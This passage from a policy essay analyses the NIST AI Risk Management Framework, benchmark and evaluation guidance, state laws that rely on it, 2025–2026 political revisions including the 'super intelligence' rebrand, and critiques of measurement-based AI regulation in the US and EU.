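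The characteristics can also conflict. The lender could protect privacy by holding less data about each applicant, but that may make its predictions less accurate, especially for small groups. NIST writes that measurement can reveal such trade-offs but can't show how to resolve them, because the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". It also leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgment.

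NIST also does not set a risk tolerance. It says organisations should follow existing laws and professional rules where they exist, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be much use where nobody can work out a tolerance. It comes closest to setting a limit when serious harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible. Development and use should then stop until the organisation can manage the risk, though the organisation itself decides whether its case is that severe.

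NIST meant to fill some of these gaps. In the roadmap it published with the framework, it listed guidance on trade-offs and on setting reasonable tolerances among its top priorities, but warned that its role would depend on resources.

### Measuring instrument or record of decisions

Two lenders could follow the AI RMF faithfully, buy the same screening software, obtain the same 8% and 14%, and still make opposite decisions. The framework is therefore mainly a way of recording decisions, and the record includes measurements. It has little of what Porter calls mechanical objectivity, because it hardly restricts the discretion of the people who use it. In this respect NIST's position is closer to that of the British actuaries who told Parliament that no formula could replace their judgment. But the actuaries were asking people to trust a profession, whereas anyone can adopt the AI RMF.

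A record of decisions is still worth having. A manager who has to write "we accept a gap of seven points" and give a reason may think harder about it, and an auditor or a court can later hold the company to what it wrote. But the record only helps people who can see it. The framework encourages organisations to tell affected communities about errors and incidents, but has no general rule requiring them to publish their tolerances, so a rejected applicant may never learn about the seven-point limit.

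When a lender says "We follow the NIST AI RMF," a borrower learns that the lender has a procedure. To know anything about the software, she would need the measurement results and the lender's risk tolerance, because neither the framework's name nor NIST's is evidence about a particular system.

### Whether standards have politics

*Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that AI standards are neither objective nor neutral. The people who write them make moral choices and work in institutions with political and economic interests. Solow-Niederman adds that standards are useful because they offer a single best method that people can apply in many places. Once people recognise that the method contains contested choices, they have less reason to adopt it everywhere, so acknowledging a standard's politics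 may make it less useful.

The AI RMF partly avoids this problem, because NIST offers no single answer to the contested questions. But leaving them open is also a political choice, because it lets the lender decide what gap is acceptable. That decision could instead have gone to Congress, a banking regulator or, as the ACLU would presumably prefer, a process in which borrowers had real power.

The main defence of this choice is that AI has too many uses for fixed limits. It is harmless for a system to recommend the wrong film one time in five, but not to refuse loans to one good borrower in five. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, adds that AI products now involve several companies, including data suppliers. A framework that each company can adapt has obvious advantages. Mueller and Yoo (2025) accept that standards involve trade-offs and cannot solve every problem,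 but they think good institutional design and government support can manage the difficulties.

This is a good argument against one limit for all AI. As with accuracy thresholds, it is weaker against a limit for a single use, such as personal loans. NIST's plan allowed for something like this. It invited organisations to write "profiles" of the framework for particular sectors, and gave hiring, criminal justice and lending as examples. But if lenders wrote the profile, they would again set their own limit.

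Critics also doubt that AI companies have the right expertise. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI risk management has drifted away from protecting the public, and that testing a model is not enough to prevent harm once an organisation uses it. It argues that assessors also need to examine the organisation and its staff, and that the people who know most about the harm often work outside the companies that develop the models. The AI RMF partly reflects this view. NIST repeatedly calls AI systems "socio-technical", and the Map function covers the setting in which an organisation will use them. But a company can choose the technical subcategories and neglect the others.

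### NIST's attempts to supply the measurement

The AI RMF refers repeatedly to TEVV, NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation, but contains no tests. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* finds a similar lack of detail in AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic. In 2026 NIST partly addressed the problem by publishing several documents and opening a testing service.

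The first, a draft numbered AI 800-2, came out on 30 January and covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid are "only beginning to emerge". The draft describes how to choose an objective and a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. Starting with the objective is sound, since a benchmark's validity depends on it. NIST notes that such tests can't meet every need but are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Those organisations may also be the least able to notice when a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

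In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil-rights groups welcomed the attempt to improve validity and hoped that NIST would expand it. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers sent NIST their findings on whether AI agents are reliable. Reliability is easy to miss in an average score, but it matters to a company that uses an agent every day. An agent that scores 80% may complete the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, or it may have an 80% chance of completing each task on each attempt. In the second case, it will complete a given task five times in a row only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

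AI 800-3, a report on statistics published in February, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). If a model answers 164 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 82%. Its accuracy on similar questions has to be estimated, and a simple calculation gives a plausible range of 76% to 87%, so a rival that scored 79% might be just as good. The report recommends statistical models that can give more precise estimates if evaluators set them up correctly. This advice is badly needed, because few of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed dealt with uncertainty. But it concerns only how far a score generalises. If a bias benchmark really measures reasoning, as Desai and colleagues suspected of BBQ, better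 statistics will give a more precise estimate of reasoning rather than bias.

On 27 July, NIST (2026) announced a testing service called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on data it keeps secret and publishes every result. People often distrust benchmark scores because a model may have seen the answers during training, and the secret data rules this out. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on variations in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public emergencies in images.

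NIST scores the emergency test with a "detection cost function". In its usual form, this is:

cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of real events) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share of non-events)

Suppose 1% of images show an emergency. System X misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other images, while system Y misses 30% but raises a false alarm on only 0.5%. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, Y has the lower weighted error per image, at 0.008 against 0.021 for X. If a miss counts ten times as much, X has the lower error, at 0.030 against 0.035 for Y. Secret data and identical scoring make the comparison fair to both developers, but the ranking depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm, and someone has to choose that weight.

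NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results may not carry over to new data and tasks, and that a published score isn't an endorsement. AITE has no test yet for lending, hiring or other decisions about people's rights.

The lender would get more direct help from NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced on 7 August as draft AI 200-2. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The lender might use one event to test the software on old loans and another to watch loan officers use it on new applications, and relate the results of both to wrongful rejection. The method makes people connect their data to a concept, which is close to what Jacobs and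 Wallach recommend. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. But because the organisation sets the objectives, a lender that leaves fairness out of them could run a technically excellent TEVV-Athlon without measuring how the software treats group B.

NIST is also writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it will hand to private standards bodies. It released one on public documentation for AI models and datasets in July 2026 and has outlined another on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The TEVV draft will provide concepts and a general approach, but NIST says it "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". As in Europe, private committees will then work on the standards, and they may change both texts. The public can read and comment on the early drafts.

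Most of this work makes measurement more careful without deciding what to measure or how good a result must be. Private companies may make some of those decisions instead. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem through a government partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A formal standard gets its authority from agreement among experts in the subject. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) warn that policymakers and companies now speak of AI evaluations as if they had the same backing, although AI companies design and promote many of them. They argue that this moves power from legislators and specialists in civil rights or privacy to AI experts.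 A private benchmark may still be excellent, and few government offices could write hundreds of good chemistry questions on their own. The concern is greatest when an agency adopts the benchmark without checking it or asking other specialists.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

The Treasury's version of the AI RMF for financial firms, published in February 2026, has 230 control objectives, more than three times the number of subcategories in the original. A control objective describes what a safeguard should achieve, which is easier to check than a general aim. This version is also voluntary, but banks are under constant supervision, and a bank that ignores the Treasury's detailed list may have to explain why. Outside banking, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what careful companies normally do, and a well-known federal framework is an obvious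 source for that.

State legislators have given NIST's voluntary guidance legal effect. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024, and has since revised, went further. It required companies that used high-risk systems to have a risk management programme and made the AI RMF one of the benchmarks for judging it. It also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation while following the framework.

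Such protection can be good policy. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to look for discrimination, and some employers in New York may have had this in mind when they decided not to publish their audits. The Texas rule rewards a company for looking. But it is hard to decide who qualifies, because NIST wrote its guidance for organisations to adapt. They can choose their own tolerances and skip parts that don't suit them, so it is unclear what would count as failing to comply, short of ignoring the document. Judges could require evidence that the company ran tests and acted on the results. If they accept a complete set of documents instead, the protection will be easiest to get for companies with the most compliance staff.

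The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change the conditions for legal protection in Texas by revising the profile, without a vote by the state's legislators. This matters more now that the White House has ordered NIST to revise the AI RMF itself.

### Whether adoption changes anything

In the framework's chapter on effectiveness, NIST in 2023 left evaluation for later and listed the benefits it expected, without claiming that following the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. Nearly all the benefits concern the organisation: clearer processes, better documentation, more awareness of trade-offs, and a stronger culture of risk management. These may well reduce harm, but a lender could gain them all and still reject good borrowers from group B at the same rate as before. NIST also cautions that using the framework won't by itself change an organisation's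 culture or give it the right incentives, and that this takes commitment from senior managers.

The roadmap also made measuring the framework's effects a priority, and NIST planned to work with specialists in programme evaluation and to collect case studies. As with any voluntary rules, the companies that adopt the framework are probably more careful than others to begin with, so a simple comparison would overstate its benefits. A better study would measure how error rates changed from before to after lenders adopted the framework, and compare that with the change at similar lenders that did not adopt it. Lenders hold those figures, and neither NIST nor the framework can require lenders to share them.

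## Political changes to NIST's framework and vocabulary, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration instructed NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (White House, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). NIST had presented the framework as a consensus document from a neutral convener. The instruction tests that claim, because a document that only explained how to measure things would contain little for a president to remove.

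### What the instruction reaches

Only one passage in the framework's core uses the plan's own words. Govern 3 gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing risk. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The core covers the environment too, but without naming climate change. An editor who took the instruction literally could finish in an afternoon. One who went by its subjects would have more to do:

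| Passage | What an organisation does under it |
|---|---|
| Govern 3 and 3.1 | Gives priority to workforce diversity, and has a varied team inform decisions about risk |
| Map 1.1 | Records possible effects on people, communities, society and the planet |
| Map 1.2 | Involves people of different backgrounds and skills in describing the system's setting, and documents who took part |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluates fairness and bias |
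| Measure 2.12 | Assesses the environmental impact of training and managing models |

Measure 2.12 makes environmental harm part of evaluating an AI system. For example, a lender might be choosing between two loan-screening models with identical error rates, one of which uses ten times as much electricity. Under Measure 2.12, the lender would record that difference. Without the measure, the lender's main prompt to consider the difference would be the mention of the planet in Map 1.1. If NIST deleted that mention too, the lender could easily overlook the difference.

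Govern 3 and Map 1.2 concern who does the assessing. A team whose members have all had steady salaries may never ask whether the software wrongly treats a seasonal worker's irregular income as a sign of risk. The lender compares groups of borrowers because of Measure 2.11. If NIST removed it, the lender could report an overall wrongful rejection rate of 10% and never discover that the rate was 8% for one group and 14% for another.

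NIST can't easily drop fairness altogether, though. The 2020 law that ordered the framework requires it to define aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias. The law doesn't name the environment or workforce diversity, so the framework's passages on those topics are easier to remove.

The word "misinformation" appears in the framework's companion profile for generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks, including harmful bias and environmental impacts, and suggests that developers estimate the energy and water a model uses. Under "information integrity" it covers false content a system spreads by accident (misinformation) and false content someone produces on purpose (disinformation). If NIST deleted this entry, a developer would still have a reason to test whether its chatbot invents drug doses, because the profile lists invented answers as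 a separate risk. But the profile would no longer cover false content as a problem for the public at large.

The Action Plan names only the framework, and NIST describes its task as revising AI RMF 1.0. Either the White House meant to include the profile, or its staff did not check which document contained the word. If NIST revises the profile, the conditions for legal protection in Texas will also change.

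### No revised text after sixteen months

In August 2026 NIST's website still described the revision as "in progress", and NIST said it would update the Playbook, its collection of practical suggestions, afterwards. No revised framework had appeared by early December, so it is too early to say whether NIST will delete a few words or whole categories of harm.

In the 2023 text, NIST promised to review the framework with formal input from the AI community by 2028 and to record the date and content of every change in a table. Minor revisions would change the second digit of the version number, and major ones the first. If NIST follows these rules, it will have to decide whether leaving out a type of harm makes the new text version 1.1 or version 2.0.

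The table would be a safeguard because it would let anyone see what had been removed. Consultation is a weaker safeguard here because the White House has already decided what to remove. NIST could invite comments on the revision, as it did on the original drafts, but commenters could expect to influence only the rest.

### A new name and task for the AI Safety Institute

The White House has already changed NIST's other AI work, so its influence there is easier to see. In late 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models and write guidance. A consortium of companies, universities and campaign groups worked with the institute.

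In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST, in a new agreement for the consortium's members, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In an earlier version, NIST had encouraged them to find and fix discriminatory behaviour related to gender, race, age or wealth.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers but concentrate on national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden foreign influence in AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026.

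These changes required no new measurement science. A researcher can change one detail in a prompt and compare a model's answers, and this method works equally well for testing whether the model treats women's loan applications or conservative opinions worse. The new agreement changed which of these problems the members should look for first, but a paper reporting the results would look equally rigorous in either case.

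Prioritizing national security is defensible, because it was part of the institute's work from the start and a small body can't prioritize everything, but the quality of the tests can't justify that choice.

### From artificial to super

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows. The White House announced the order the same day in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order leaves statutes, regulations, contracts and other existing documents unchanged.

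Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea of renaming AI to the launch of the Action Plan, when Trump complained that he couldn't stand the name. He announced the new name at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, this poll is the only consultation cited in the order to agencies. Trump held it after he had told the UN that American documents would change.

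The order takes its definition from existing law. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that "super intelligence" for now covers the same systems as the statutory definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet objectives set by people. The NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the government's main funder of medical research, reproduces the statute's wording with "[Super]" in place of "artificial".

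Outside the government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order's definition of super intelligence is far broader, and includes spam filters and software that wrongly rejects one good borrower in seven. In the terms Jacobs and Wallach use for measures, the label lacks validity because it implies a level of ability that the definition doesn't require.

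The White House argues that today's leading systems far exceed what people had in mind when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. That is a reasonable description of the best models and would support a new word for them. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, would reserve "SI" for systems near or above the threshold of superintelligence. Neither term came from measurement. John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and computer scientists have argued about the word "intelligence" ever since.

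### The new words at NIST

NIST changed its main AI page within a day. The new page, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps the date of the one it replaced and describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts" in research, testing and standards. The AI Risk Management Framework appears under the new heading with its old name, which is consistent with the order's exemption for existing documents. A revised edition would presumably have to use the new vocabulary.

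New documents already use the term "SI". On 2 November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop about handling incidents such as cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse. More than 400 people attended the workshop in May, four months before the order, but the report describes them as discussing "SI incidents".

A week later NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning, with a new index for attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", and invited comments until 18 December. The draft is meant to establish a common language for the field. NIST describes its terms as consistent with the research literature, but that literature uses the term "AI" for these systems. The centre that Lutnick renamed in 2025 also has a new name, and appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),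 which announced a draft on 24 November.

The new name may not have made the technical advice in these drafts any worse, since an attack that steals a model's training data works the same way whatever the model is called. But a common vocabulary is one of the more useful things a standards agency provides, and companies now have two. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. A bank in Los Angeles, for example, may have to explain to an auditor that its AI policy follows federal guidance on SI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has already ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

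Federal agencies also use the terms inconsistently. Giella found both on several departments' websites. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

### Removing ideology, or removing harms

The administration argues that NIST had put ideology into a technical document. The Action Plan calls for AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas". An executive order discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to AI's reliability, on the grounds that it distorts facts about sex and race. In a well-known example from 2024, Google's Gemini was asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and drew some of them as Black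 or Asian, and Google had to suspend the feature.

Parts of the framework are open to this criticism. NIST says that a diverse team shares ideas more openly and so notices more risks, but the passage cites no evidence for this. An organisation might reasonably think that expertise in lending matters more than demographics when it checks lending software. The term "misinformation" raises a different problem, because someone has to decide what is false, and companies that want to please the government may then suppress lawful opinions.

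A system that draws historical soldiers inaccurately fails the 2023 framework's test of validity and reliability, so Google would have had good reason under that text to record Gemini's pictures as a fault. The Gemini example therefore doesn't show that the framework needed these deletions.

Critics of the instruction worry less about individual words than about how readers will understand the revised framework. It could keep its four functions, nearly all of its subcategories and NIST's name. A company using it could still measure, document and manage risks carefully, but the framework would no longer prompt it to look at some of the harms. Someone who had never seen the 2023 version might assume that technical study had produced the shorter list.

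Critics can also point out that the administration is replacing one contested concept with another. No one can test for "ideological bias" without first defining it. If a chatbot says that human activity is warming the planet, one official may record the answer as accurate and another may record it as biased, and better statistics will not settle their disagreement.

The administration's and the critics' readings both imply that the contents of the framework were a choice about values. Engineers can measure how much electricity a model uses, but no measurement can establish that a lender ought to care. In 2023, after a long public consultation, NIST decided that lenders should. The White House decided otherwise in 2025, but leaving the environment out of a list of harms is as much a choice about values as including it.

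Like the legislators who wrote the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, an elected president has some claim to decide which harms the government cares about, and arguably a better claim than NIST's unelected staff. But being elected doesn't make the resulting document more objective in either case, and objectivity is what the Action Plan claims to be restoring.

The episode also shows that NIST has little independence in deciding what its guidance covers. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose head answers to the president, and the framework's status as a consensus document gave the organisations that helped to write it no power to protect it. NIST may have more independence over methods, since the Action Plan's instruction concerns subjects and doesn't affect NIST's advice on how to calculate the uncertainty of a benchmark score. Independence over methods would have been enough for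 most of NIST's history, when choosing to measure something like the length of a metal bar didn't need a president's approval, but deciding what to measure is a large part of the work on AI.

### The same change in Europe

The president of the European Commission could not order officials to delete the rules on bias in Article 10 of the AI Act. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to accept it. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months even with a deadline approaching, and legislators rejected parts of the Commission's proposal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still prohibit discrimination after an amendment, and the Court of Justice can annul a law that violates the Charter.

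The guidelines and standards that fill in the Act's details are easier to change than the Act itself. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines without a vote in Parliament, and private committees can revise the standards. A government that wanted European companies to pay less attention to some kind of harm would probably have more success seeking changes to these than to the Act. It would also attract less notice, because few voters read guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

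American statutes are also harder to change than NIST's guidance, so Trump's order had to use the existing legal definition of AI. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, but only Congress can enact one. Lieu has promised that from 2027 Congress will keep calling the technology artificial intelligence.

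## What critics say measurement displaces, and the replies

In 2025 the White House publicly told NIST which harms to remove from its framework. Critics of measurement-based AI rules think important questions also drop out all the time without any instruction, because people come to treat a risk score or a test result as the answer to them. The critics disagree about what gets left out. Some say it is moral reasoning or democratic choice, and others say it is the victims, the option of not building a system, or the business interests behind it. The evidence is better for some of these losses than for others.

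### Moral reasoning and compliance

The worry about compliance began as a worry about public relations. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) describes how technology companies used the word "ethics" to support self-regulation, which critics call ethics washing. People who had seen this misuse began to dismiss moral philosophy itself as a façade or an academic luxury. Bietti calls this reaction ethics bashing and considers it a mistake too. Both sides treat ethics as something an organisation can set up, such as an ethics board. Bietti instead sees it as a form of inquiry that lets people question any practice, including the rules meant to govern it.

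If that is right, compliance can displace ethics even when everyone is sincere. A team may carefully check whether it has met the requirements and never ask whether they are the right ones.

Hasib and Eko (2026), in *Between Duty and Discipline*, make a version of this argument about the AI Act. They coded the Act and a 2024 United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, for two sets of ideas. The first comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. The second is Michel Foucault's "governmentality", roughly the ways institutions steer people's behaviour, for instance by classifying and monitoring them. They found both sets in both documents. The Act appeals to dignity and autonomy, but it works largely through risk categories and companies' self-assessments, and its legal basis is the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Hasib and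 Eko conclude that the Act makes protecting rights a condition for selling a product, whereas Kant would have made it an unconditional duty.

Their evidence is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. They count the bans on manipulation and the duty to label deepfakes as Kantian, and both are binding. Coding a text also can't show how companies or inspectors reason when they apply it. Kant isn't clearly on the critics' side either. Hasib and Eko distinguish three versions of his basic principle, and the first requires people to act only on rules that they could want everyone to follow. A fixed test that treats every applicant alike has some of that quality, as Porter's defence of rules would suggest, but a test score can't capture the second version, which is about not using people.

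In *Fairness in AI systems development*, Westerstrand (2025) compares the Act with John Rawls's theory of justice to show more concretely what compliance leaves out. Rawls puts equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle last, which permits inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Westerstrand finds that the Act gives limited support to all three, and asks what should guide a developer who has to choose between two fairness metrics.

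Rawls's difference principle can sometimes help with that choice. A developer can get a perfect ratio of error rates between groups by making a face recognition system equally bad for everyone, and a test that used only the ratio would miss the problem. Under the difference principle, the change is objectionable because the group that had the most errors gains nothing. The principle is less helpful with COMPAS, where people disagreed about which kind of error mattered.

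New York's hiring law is a good test of whether measurement displaces moral reasoning, because the law is almost entirely a matter of compliance. An employer can comply even if its hiring tool has a very low impact ratio, but Wright and colleagues still expected the law to make some employers think about whether they needed such tools. Critics would also need to show that employers reasoned more carefully before the law, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

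The ethics guidelines before the AI Act weren't always a high standard either. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, complain that the 2018 draft of the EU's guidelines reduced fundamental rights to principles such as "do good" and "do no harm". They want ethics to be the law's "critical best friend", which keeps questioning legal rules without replacing them. Their model is British healthcare, where professional ethics and regulation have long influenced each other. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) also rejects a choice between ethics and law, arguing that human rights belong to both.

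Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can also obscure people's own responsibility for the values that AI systems embody. For example, if hiring software has learned from managers' biased ratings, an employer that blames the software lets the managers avoid responsibility.

### Democratic decisions and expert procedure

Unver's 2026 paper *From Technocracy to Democracy* examines three instruments in the AI Act: harmonised standards, voluntary codes of conduct for systems that aren't high-risk, and regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Unver asks of each who takes part, whether they debate competing values, and who answers to the public for the result.

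None of the three (standards, codes and sandboxes) does well. Work on standards favours organisations with experts and money to spare, and companies largely interpret their own codes. Sandboxes usually admit selected firms and regulators but not the people the systems will be used on. Unver compares sandboxes with trials of driverless cars in Britain and the United States, where industry and regulators largely set the terms and local road users had little say. Unver's deeper objection is that expert procedure makes a political choice look technical, and few people will demand a vote on an acceptable error rate if they think it is an engineering question.

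Defenders can reply that no parliament could vote on every test protocol, and that politicians have kept some technical decisions for themselves. For example, legislators wrote the computing threshold of 10^25 operations into the Act, though it is as technical as anything in a standard. Decisions that involve numbers can therefore still be made through democratic politics.

The draft standard on bias supports Unver only in part. Gornet and Maxwell would let the committee specify how to measure bias and have someone with a public mandate set the limit, but nobody with a mandate has set one. Unver worries mostly about experts deciding in place of citizens, but here a company's compliance manager may end up setting the limit.

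Measurement can also help democracy. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that democracies should mainly examine the policy an AI system embeds, rather than ask whether the system violates rights. Software that rejects 14% of good borrowers in one group and 8% in another applies a lending policy, even if nobody at the bank adopted one. Someone has to measure those rejection rates before voters can debate the policy.

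### What a rejected applicant can do

Risk assessment deals with people in groups. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) notes that the concept of risk developed alongside insurance and statistics, and that analysts have often judged what is acceptable by its effect on an average person, typically a white man. Analysts can overlook people who differ from that average, and they may dismiss even an immense harm to one person if many others benefit. Kaminski also found it odd that the 2021 draft of the AI Act, meant largely to protect rights, gave no rights to the individuals affected.

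The final Act does give some rights to people affected by AI systems. Suppose an employer uses CV-ranking software and rejects an applicant. Article 26 requires the employer to tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist such decisions. If the decision affects her significantly and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 gives her the right to ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, so a campaign group could complain on her behalf.

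A rejected job applicant might be told, truthfully, that the software ranked her 46th out of 300 because it gave little weight to her years abroad, and that the recruiters read only the first 20 applications. She might spot a mistake in that explanation, but she wouldn't learn how other women had fared, and identifying discrimination usually requires such a comparison. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also doesn't entitle her to a new decision or to compensation.

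Her right to complain is also limited, because the authority has to take her complaint into account but the Act doesn't promise her a ruling. EU data protection law is stronger, because it requires the authority to tell complainants the outcome and lets them go to court if it doesn't. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation only if the system is high-risk, so she loses that right if the provider uses the exemption in Article 6(3) to classify its own product as not high-risk.

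To get compensation, she has to rely on other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but dropped it in 2025. Revised rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they apply to losses such as injury and property damage, not to discrimination. She can still sue the employer under discrimination law.

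The critics are mostly right about remedies, though it isn't clear that measurement is to blame. Kaminski accepts that American liability law would miss many AI harms anyway, because the harms are often small and cumulative, and victims struggle to prove what caused them. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, which includes her summary of the argument, adds that many of the harms haven't happened yet when a victim would need to sue. In European discrimination cases, a claimant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. The software's selection rates for men and women could be such facts. The provider may well have calculated them, but under the Act, such results go to the authorities and not to the claimant.

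### Whether to use a system at all

The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin uses the term "techno-correctionist" for the habit of fixing a technology instead of asking whether to use it, and Kaminski applies the term to risk regulation.

The AI Act's prohibitions are a counterexample to this criticism. Article 5 bans some uses of emotion recognition and crime prediction, certain forms of social scoring, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A company can't make a banned scoring system legal by showing that it is 99% accurate. Legislators added two more bans in 2026, so they were still considering which uses to prohibit after the Act came into force.

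The EU's legislators largely kept the question of which AI uses to allow to themselves, because only they can add a ban. The Act more or less assumes that the uses they left legal will go ahead. Hasib and Eko give the example of live facial recognition. The Act's preamble acknowledges that the technology can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from demonstrating, but the Act still lets the police use it in some cases.

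Bans also have a drawback that critics tend to overlook. A ban on hiring software would send applicants back to human recruiters, who may treat them worse.

Kaminski lists several options between a ban and a duty to manage risk that AI laws rarely use, including licences, with or without conditions, compulsory off switches, and limits beyond which an organisation must shut a system down. A licence would make a regulator decide whether a system should be used before anyone used it. A city could license hiring software on condition that its impact ratio stayed above some level, and withdraw the licence if it didn't. Medicines are licensed in a similar way, and their makers have to produce far more statistics than the AI Act demands. Regulators can therefore require measurement and still decide whether a system should be used. The AI Act mostly excludes that decision by letting companies go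 ahead once they have assessed themselves.

### Power and economic interest

*Talking Past Each Other?*, a 2024 study by Evers, compares how the European Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. Evers applied critical discourse analysis, which examines how language reflects and supports power, to guidelines, corporate principles, blogs, videos and consultation responses. She checked whether all three used the same words and whether they meant the same things by them.

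While the rules were voluntary, the Commission and the companies used much the same words. All three endorsed fairness and treated it largely as a matter of finding and removing bias by technical means. Their meanings differed slightly. The Commission's 2019 guidelines included a company's business model in what should be explained and mentioned unfair competition as a source of harm, but the companies' texts did neither. Google presented early work on fairness partly as a way to save engineering time. Evers calls this discourse "depoliticised" because the shared vocabulary hid conflicts over money and power.

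The conflicts surfaced when the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021. The draft gave authorities access to training data and, where necessary, source code. Google and Microsoft objected, citing privacy, security and trade secrets. The draft also required data to be "free of errors and complete", which Google called technically infeasible. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Both companies wanted the law to set standards for results rather than prescribe methods. Microsoft suggested, for example, that a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups.

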